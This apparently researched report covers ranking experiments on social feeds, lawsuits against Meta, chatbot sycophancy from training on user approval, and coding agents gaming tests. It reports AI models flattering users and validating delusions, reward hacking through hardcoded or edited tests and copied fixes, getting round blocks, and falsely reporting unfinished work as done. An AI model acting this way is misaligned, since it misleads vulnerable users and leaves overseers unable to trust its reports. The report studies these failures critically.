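Stray and colleagues extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X and ran it for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. Their extension intercepted the first few dozen posts that a platform sent to a user's desktop browser, and changed the selection or order before the user saw them. The sample consisted of 9,386 American adults. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group, who kept the platform's own ranking, or to one of five alternatives:

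- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, and also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones that would surprise partisans, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
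- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed.

The main measure was affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of growth. Part of the change came from participants feeling less warmly about their own party. *Add News* and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 standard deviations, and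 were the only two rankings whose individual effects were significant.

These effects are small, and the polarization result is not very secure. Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one crossing the usual 5% significance threshold. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although dropout did not differ between the groups. But all five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, and the effect was close in size to the one Piccardi and colleagues found.

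The effect may also be bigger if a platform makes such a change for everyone. The extension could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their browsing. Participants' friends kept their old feeds, and people who write posts for a living had no reason to write differently. They might write more constructive posts if a platform rewarded them, but the experiment could not test this.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different changes. A chronological feed removes the engagement score but adds nothing that favours better posts, whereas the later rankings selected for particular qualities. On this evidence, the choice of ranking clearly affects what people see but has a modest effect on how much they dislike the other party.

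### The trials and settlements

Most of the recent lawsuits have been about teenagers and compulsive use, not politics. US law has long protected platforms from liability for what their users post, so the states that sued Meta challenged its product design, business practices and alleged misrepresentations (Fortune, 2026). California's lawyer told the jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide" the harm.

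The first individual case to reach a verdict was decided in Los Angeles in March 2026. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube also appealed, according to KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

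Also in March, a jury in New Mexico sided with the state, which had accused Meta of knowingly damaging children's mental health and hiding what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. The jury found thousands of violations, with penalties totaling $375 million. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harms to young people and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, among other measures. Meta disagrees with the verdict, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). A New Mexico judge added a $25 billion penalty in October, which Meta plans to appeal, but that penalty has little to do with engagement ranking. It followed a jury's finding that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech.

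The biggest agreement came on August 26, 2026, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland, California. Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states, as Ortutay and Chan report. Of that, $12.1 billion is guaranteed, and the other $5 billion depends on whether other large platforms adopt similar protections, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). The $18 billion figure in some reports includes a separate deal with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). Averaged over ten years, the full $17 billion is $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

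The sum is a poor estimate of the harm done by feeds. It was negotiated, and Connecticut's attorney general said it also covers Meta's conduct in the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal (MLex, 2026).

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms for users under 18, which were subject to court approval:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
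- a default block from midnight to 6 a.m.
- no notifications overnight or during school hours by default
- no display of how many likes or reactions a post has
- the option of a feed that is not personalized

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies.

A second individual trial began in Los Angeles in late October. The two teenage plaintiffs blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. One settled with Meta just before jury selection and the other during it. Their claims against Snap, the owner of Snapchat, were still proceeding on November 1, according to MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026). Thousands of similar lawsuits are pending.

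### Verdicts and the causes of poor mental health

These cases do not establish how much feeds affect teenagers in general. The Los Angeles jury found that two companies had been negligent and owed one young woman money, and civil juries generally need only find a claim more likely than not. The New Mexico case was partly about what Meta hid, and a company can break the law by concealing a risk even if the average size of that risk is unknown. The August settlement ended a trial before the jury reached a verdict.

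The cases also concern whole products. Teenagers encounter autoplay, notifications, like counts and the ranking formula together, so a verdict against the product cannot establish how much of the harm, if any, came from the ranking.

There is little research on how feed ranking affects mental health. Stray and colleagues measured well-being with a standard five-question index, which asks people whether they have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. They detected no change under the alternative rankings. They also cite a study that repeatedly surveyed people as they used Twitter and found that use was correlated with lower well-being in the short term, but people may open the app when they already feel low.

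The null result on well-being is weak evidence that the platforms are safe for teenagers. The participants were adults who kept using the platforms with only part of their feeds altered, so the experiment compared one ranking with another. The plaintiffs claim that heavy use from childhood damaged them, and testing that would require varying how much young people use the platforms over a long period.

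Meta, YouTube and the other companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people, and say they have worked to make the platforms safe. Meta has added separate accounts for teenagers, with restrictions on messaging and content. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its record on child safety at the Oakland trial. MLex quoted Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, as saying that teenagers "move fluidly across dozens of apps". Mahoney was calling for rules that cover the whole industry, but teenagers' use of many apps also makes it harder to blame one company for a teenager's distress.

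The companies also have a legal argument based on free speech. An article in Lawfare notes that the US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about its feed. It also says that a federal appeals court provisionally blocked a California law restricting like counts because the state had less restrictive ways to protect minors. It argues that states should not obtain through a settlement what they could not impose by law. If this argument succeeds, it would limit the available remedies even where the harm is real.

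Béjar testified that Meta put profit ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed users' mental health. Once a user puts the product down, he said, the company is "not going to make any money", as quoted by Ortutay and Chan. Béjar is a critic who testified for the states, but the trials have also made public thousands of internal documents that other people can check. This evidence helps to establish what Meta valued and knew, but not how many teenagers became ill as a result.

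### Whether better ranking costs engagement

The settlement limits teenagers' time but requires little change to the ranking. A company that wanted to go further would have to estimate how much engagement it would lose. If platforms already rank posts to maximize the time users spend, any other ranking should reduce that time.

Stray and colleagues found that, averaged across the five alternatives, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. On Facebook, that is a little over two hours a year for each user. *Diverse Approval* was the exception, as it had no significant effect on active time on Facebook or Reddit and significantly reduced it on X. They conclude that we cannot assume every platform has reached the point where any gain for society must hurt the business.

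The result for X is good evidence that the trade-off is not universal, but weaker evidence that X could switch at no cost. The extension recorded only desktop use, so it would have missed any change in phone use. Advertising income also depends on more than time spent. Extra time can even mean that a feed has become worse, since people who have to scroll further to find what they came for also stay longer.

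Participants' reports of their experience on the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The survey asked whether they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, been affected negatively, or seen content that was bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts that users did not follow, and *Challenging Stereotypes* removed other posts to make room. Stray and colleagues do not know the cause, but suggest that users may have missed posts they valued or found the news upsetting.

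*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* looks like the best compromise of the five. It reduced polarization and increased general trust in other people, without a significant decline in reported experience. It probably helped that it only rearranged posts the platform had already selected. Facebook users would still spend slightly less time on the site, and competition makes even a small loss hard for one platform to accept alone. The August settlement accounts for this by lowering the default limit for teenagers from two hours a day to one only if other platforms agree to similar terms.

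## Chatbots trained on user approval

Feed software infers what people like from what they click, but chatbot developers can also ask them directly. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both let users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers also have raters pick the better of two replies to the same prompt. Approval is a better measure than clicks in one respect, because someone who regrets reading an answer can mark it down. But people may also approve of an answer because it tells them they are right.

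### How ratings become behaviour

Developers train a reward model on these judgements and use its scores in reinforcement learning, so the chatbot gives more of the replies that people would probably approve of. If people approve of agreement slightly more often than disagreement, the reward model learns that pattern, and training can amplify it. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what is true or useful, which can arise without anyone telling the chatbot to flatter.

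Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the timing of users' ratings makes this drift predictable. A user rates advice about a marriage at the end of the chat, but it may take weeks to become clear whether the advice was good, and by then nobody is collecting ratings. Ratings also don't reliably distinguish comforting someone from endorsing what they plan to do, since both feel supportive.

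Developers usually combine several scores, so the effect of user approval depends on its weight. Suppose a user describes a risky plan to quit a job, and the chatbot can either praise the plan or question it. On a made-up scale, praise scores 0.5 for accuracy and helpfulness and 0.8 for predicted approval, while questioning scores 0.7 and 0.4. If approval has a tenth of the total weight, questioning scores 0.67 and praise scores 0.53. At a third, the two replies tie, and above that training favours praise.

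### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI added a score of this kind to the training of GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the score came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

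OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's automated tests of maths, coding and chat looked good. The company's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide, and none of the tests that could have held up the release measured sycophancy. In an A/B trial, a small share of users received the new version and seemed to like it.

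The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which partly reflected the same approval that training had just raised. The only warning came from staff who tried the model by hand. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good trial results over this vague unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

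OpenAI's account describes the sequence of events in detail but is less conclusive about the cause. The company changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. As with the goblins, it did not report retraining the model without the suspect reward. It also did not measure how many people acted on bad advice during those few days.

The thumbs signal probably made existing sycophancy worse. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* mentions a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. If he is right, some of the flattery was a product decision. But OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so the April behaviour departed from the company's stated goal.

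GPT-4o still had devoted users. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that these users liked the model's warmth and wanted more time to move their work to its successors. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to software developers. It noted that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to recreate it.

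Sources differ on why OpenAI retired GPT-4o. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms*, attributes the retirement to eight lawsuits. OpenAI's announcement cites low usage and improvements in newer models, and does not mention the suits.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The most thorough measurement of sycophancy in personal advice comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on three sets of prompts:

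- 3,027 general requests for advice, each paired with a reply from a columnist or a Reddit user
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the forum's verdict was yes
- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as deceiving a partner

The preprint reports that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 gives 49%, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). Both figures are gaps in percentage points, not relative increases. On the general requests, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, more than twice as often.

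On the Reddit posts, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers had selected only posts on which the forum had ruled against the poster, so the human figure was zero by design. The models had to answer with a verdict alone, so random guessing would also have cleared about half of the posters. Without a matching set of posts whose writers were in the right, this test cannot distinguish a bias towards the user from poor judgement of quarrels. The models differed widely, from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen. On the harmful acts, the models' average endorsement rate was 47%, with no human figure for comparison.

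The advice result is the strongest of the three, but the 87% covers only the minority of replies in which a model explicitly took a side. GPT-4o, itself one of the models tested, labelled each reply, and the main analysis dropped those that were neutral or only implicitly supportive. That left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027. Cheng and colleagues report the same pattern under other ways of counting.

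Stanford reports that models rarely told users outright that they were right, and tended to affirm them in neutral, academic-sounding language instead. One user, who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, asked whether this had been wrong. The model called it unconventional but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

### What affirmation does to people

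Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments. In one, 804 participants read about a dispute taken from Reddit and imagined being the person the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds.

Participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize, make things better or change their behaviour. The table gives the difference in ratings between people who received the sycophantic replies and those who received the critical ones.

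| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right (1–7 scale) | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict (1–7 scale) | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic model 6–9% more. They described it as objective about as often as people described the critical one, which suggests that they did not notice the slant.

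The published version adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, and the main results held up. The Decoder reports that 75% of people who received critical replies apologized or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute, compared with 50% of those who received sycophantic replies. Neither a cooler, more machine-like tone nor telling participants whether a reply came from a human or an AI changed how sycophancy affected their judgement.

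Random assignment makes this good evidence that a chatbot's stance affects what people think just after a conversation. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because neither group talked to a neutral chatbot. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of agreement with the effect of criticism, and a balanced chatbot would presumably have produced results between the two. The real conflicts were also ambiguous by design, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The researchers did not follow up to see whether participants reconciled.

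The ratings matter most for training. Developers have a great many ratings to learn from, so even a modest advantage can shape a model if it is consistent. The 9% advantage in rated quality is modest, given that the alternative was a chatbot that kept telling people they had behaved badly.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Experiments on staged chats cannot show how often such things happen in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data outsiders rarely see.

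They looked for three kinds of distortion. In reality distortion, the chatbot leads someone towards false beliefs, for example by agreeing that relatives are spying on them. In value judgement distortion, a user lets the chatbot make moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person, and ends up with judgements that are not really their own. In action distortion, a user lets the chatbot make a personal decision or write a personal message, and so acts against their own values.

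Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out irrelevant conversations such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then acted as a model judge, labelling the remaining transcripts against a written rubric. It rated each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as a user regretting a message Claude had drafted. Anthropic published some of the rates below in a plain-language summary of the study.

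| Kind of distortion | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Action | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Reality distortion most often came from sycophantic validation. In the worst examples, Claude answered claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches as proof of a conspiracy. Users usually asked for this validation and then built on it, and Claude rarely invented claims outright.

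Severe cases are a small share of conversations, but a widely used chatbot can still produce many of them. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

All of these figures measure only the potential for a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about an illness, but who, if good, uses that position in the patient's interest. A transcript may show that someone asked Claude what to text an ex-partner, but it doesn't show what the person valued, whether they sent the text, or what they would have written alone.

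The signs of actual distortion come closer to measuring harm, but they can lead to both undercounting and overcounting. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the chat to say so. But a user who thanks Claude for opening their eyes may have held the belief before the conversation started.

The judge's mistakes can also distort the rates. Its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. If the judge flags something once in 6,000 conversations, one false alarm in every 10,000 would make up more than half of the flags. Researchers can correct for such errors if they know how often the judge makes them. The order of magnitude is more trustworthy than the exact rates, and both apply only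 to Claude.

### What the thumbs ratings miss

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People who rate conversations are not typical users, but a developer could train on their ratings.

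When there were signs that a distortion had really happened, the pattern held only for false beliefs. Ratings stayed above average if users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but fell below average if they appeared to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. Users can mark down advice they regret, but those who still believe a falsehood have no reason to complain about it, so approval is least useful as a warning when users are most thoroughly deceived.

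A reward model does not have to copy users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over someone's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used best-of-*n* sampling to see which replies the reward model preferred. Selecting more strongly for the replies it preferred barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement. This is a better result than raw approval would predict, but the reward model still gave little protection. Because the prompts were artificial, the test does not show how often this occurs in practice.

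### Lawsuits over suicides and delusions

The most serious claims about sycophancy come from lawsuits and are so far only allegations. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information on how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The motion that led to the coordination order discussed eight cases, five of which concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

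More suits followed, including one by Florida in June. A Canadian mother sued over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). A man with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*).

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14. Eight came from state attorneys general, four came from individuals who say the products harmed them, and one is a proposed class action about children's data. Excluding the class action, the suits mentioned here total at least 27. The Decoder reports that Google faces a similar claim over its Gemini chatbot.

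Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, gives the plaintiffs' side of three of the October cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say that the chatbot convinced him that life was suffering, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. The other two plaintiffs say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which they are recovering.

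The state suits describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways to increase engagement and make users dependent, an argument similar to one made in the cases against Meta. Their main claim, though, is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. As in New Mexico's case against Meta, a state might win on that claim without proving how much harm the product caused.

The February order decided how the California courts would manage the cases and did not rule on whether the claims were true. On October 18, Bernard and Hendrix said that courts in nine states, working in parallel, had yet to consider many of the states' claims.

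### Cause, and people whom chatbots help

The evidence is weaker for the more serious alleged harms. Cheng and colleagues' experiments show that an affirming chatbot can make people surer of themselves for at least a few minutes. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude validated what looked like delusions and users seemed to act on them, sometimes by ending relationships. The evidence discussed here for psychosis and suicide consists of individual histories.

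Those histories are hard to interpret because causation can run both ways. Someone who is becoming ill may stop sleeping, withdraw from friends and spend more hours with a chatbot, whatever it says. About one in 300 of the Claude conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, and in any group that size some people will die by suicide. We therefore cannot infer from the number of known cases how many deaths, if any, a less agreeable chatbot would have prevented. Comparing similar users who received more and less agreeable versions of a model would provide better evidence, but it would require data that the companies hold.

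This uncertainty does not excuse chatbot replies that encourage a suicidal person to act. A detailed transcript may persuade a court that a chatbot contributed to one death even if the average effect across users is unknown. Developers also have little reason to wait for a population estimate before fixing plainly dangerous replies.

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies and valued them as emotional support. Other users complained that ChatGPT fed their health anxiety or approved of every business idea, including deliberately bad ones. About 1.4% of the discussion raised concerns about addiction.

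The researchers searched for words related to sycophancy, so these figures do not measure how common either experience is. People can also feel supported without getting better. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Luettgau and others in which people readily took personal advice from chatbots, but their well-being did not improve. Still, an isolated person who loses a source of comfort may have nothing to replace it, and a developer that removes all warmth from a chatbot could also do harm.

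### Attachment and companion apps

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, so attachment is part of what they sell. Their makers could increase the time users spend on the app by making the character needier or more flattering. Tech Justice Law says it helped bring the first lawsuits over harm from a companion-style product, which were against Character AI.

People also become attached to chatbots sold as general assistants. Anthropic found severe attachment in about one in 1,200 Claude conversations. Attached users most often treated the chatbot as a substitute therapist, and treating it as a romantic partner was also common. Users built much of the relationship themselves, and some wrote "memory files", including anniversary dates, to preserve it from one chat to the next.

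That makes it hard to blame design for all of the attachment in companion apps. A good test would vary one feature, such as how the character responds when a user tries to leave, and record how long people stay. Cheng and colleagues found that people were 13% more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side, which is suggestive. But they measured what people said they would do after a single session and didn't track how much time they later spent with the chatbot.

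### Fixes and recent measurements

After the April rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. These changes address what went wrong by adding checks that do not depend on users' approval. How well they work depends on whether OpenAI is willing to hold back a model that its users like.

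Simple instructions can also help. The Stanford team found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" made it more critical. Reddit users described asking the chatbot to play a tougher character or checking its answers against another company's model. These methods only help people who already suspect a problem, and most participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments apparently did not suspect one.

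Developers also face pressure in the other direction. When it retired GPT-4o, OpenAI said that user feedback had shaped the personality of later models, and promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses". It now offers controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Offering them respects users' choices, but does not separate a friendly tone from agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that tone made no difference to participants' judgements about their conflict, so a developer could in principle remove the endorsement without making the chatbot less warm.

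Anderson and colleagues propose that providers offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users could choose a coach that challenges them, and the developer would reward outcomes such as less regret or steady progress towards a goal. Users could still overrule the chatbot. The proposal is sensible, but these outcomes take weeks to appear and are expensive to collect, which is why developers rely on quick ratings. The people who most need a challenge may also be the least likely to switch the mode on.

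Recent measurements don't make clear whether chatbots are getting better. Cheng and colleagues tested the models in their 2026 *Science* paper between March and August 2025, and companies have since released several newer generations. Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, but its summary of the Claude study gives no figures for the decline. Yet among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025.

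Troubling conversations may have become a larger share of user feedback because users grew more willing to discuss personal crises, because they had fewer basic failures to report, or both. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models but was too gradual for the release alone to explain it. Anthropic notes that its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges, whereas a person may give up their own judgement gradually over many chats.

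## Coding agents that make unfinished work look finished

Coding agents are language models that can read and edit a project's files and run commands, sometimes for hours without supervision. Developers train them partly on tasks that a computer can mark automatically with tests. These tests seem to give a better score than user approval, because they run the program to check whether it works and flattery doesn't affect the result, but an agent can pass them without producing working software. It can also report success without finishing the job.

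### How passing tests replaces doing the task

During training, a coding agent repeatedly attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program. After each attempt, the training software runs tests that each give the program an input and compare the output with the expected answer. Attempts that pass earn a high score, which reinforces whatever the agent did in them.

The tests cover only some of the inputs the program will meet. Suppose the task is to write a program that calculates 8% sales tax, and the tests try orders of $10, $50 and $200. An agent could write a program that works like this:

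- If the order is $10, answer $0.80.
- If the order is $50, answer $4.
- If the order is $200, answer $16.
- For any other order, answer zero.

This program passes every test but charges almost every real customer the wrong tax. An agent that can edit the test files could also change the tests so that they always pass. Either trick earns the same score as a correct solution, so training reinforces it just as strongly.

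Real agents have done this on a larger scale. The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Bingchen Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from file parsers to operating system kernels. The agents could see some of the tests, but not the ones that simulated real use. Every leading model did about as well as possible on the visible tests but systematically failed hidden ones. One solution was a 2,900-line table of memorized test cases.

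Developers can block the tricks they know about, but agents can still raise their scores by finding others. Rogero reports that when the Qwen team, which trains language models, blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

### Why the same pressure affects reports

An agent usually ends a task with a written report of what it did. Tests cannot fully check some work, such as a security review, so a person or another model may grade it, and that grader may rely on the report. Suppose the grader gives one point for work it believes is finished and zero otherwise, and misses 70% of false claims. A stuck agent then earns an average of 0.7 points if it claims success and zero if it admits failure. Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards a chatbot for guessing in the same way.

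Overselling is reporting work as more complete or better checked than the agent's own records show. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, point out that on an easy task the agent may as well do the work it reports. As tasks get longer and more tedious, the work takes more effort, but claiming to have done it still takes little.

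Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation, though they did not test which of the two is right. If the agent could finish every training task, its claims of success would all have been true, and training would never have separated finishing from claiming to finish. The difference would appear only when customers set harder tasks.

OpenAI says in its 2025 safety report on GPT-5 that models can learn during reinforcement learning to "trick" fallible graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. Its earlier model o3 sometimes said it had completed tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting what it couldn't do. On a test of coding tasks with obstacles of this kind, GPT-5's reasoning version gave deceptive answers 17% of the time, compared with 47% for o3.

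That is a large improvement, but the problem remains. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after adopting this training. When these models left part of a review undone, they either claimed to have finished or didn't mention the gap 94% of the time.

### Cheating on tests in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2025 the independent evaluator METR was finding frequent reward hacking in leading models. Rogero reproduces a table from METR's June 2025 report, in which models cheated in 80% of attempts under the original prompt. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference. Asking the model not to reward hack reduced the rate to 70%, as did telling it that researchers would use the code to fight Alzheimer's disease. The rate rose to 95% with a request to use only methods the task's designer probably intended. The table gives no sample sizes, so the differences between prompts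 may be partly due to chance, but none of the requests came close to stopping the cheating.

Coding agents can also pass tests by looking up the answers. Benchmarks often use bugs that people have already fixed in public projects, so the fixes are online. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a 2026 study of this problem by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which attempts had passed. The reviewing model classified 63% of Opus's successful solutions as retrieved rather than derived. In 57% of all attempts, Opus had found the accepted fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the project's stored history for the fix.

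Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The 63% figure for Opus corresponds to about 400 retrieved solutions. Opus solved only about 100 fewer tasks when it could no longer look them up, so it could probably have solved roughly three-quarters of those 400 without help.

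A programmer who uses a good fix found online has done nothing wrong, and Jain accepts that some tests should allow this. The harm comes when people use scores from such tests to predict how an agent will handle a bug that nobody has fixed. On a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 led the older Opus 4.6 by 15 points with open access and by 6 without it. A company that relied on the 15-point figure would overestimate what it gained by switching.

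Cheating can also make a capability test almost useless. METR's estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts to cheat, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

### What developers object to

Benchmark scores do not measure what happens to people who use agents at work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories. About 14,800 sessions came from chat logs that developers made public between September 2024 and April 2026. The rest came from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions recorded in early 2026 by developers who had agreed to publish them.

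Tang and colleagues counted an episode of misalignment only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the conversation. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 possible episodes, and a second pass rejected those without enough evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine. GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode with one or more of seven forms of misalignment, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

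| Form | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit rule | 38.3% | Turning a minimal database change into a full migration |
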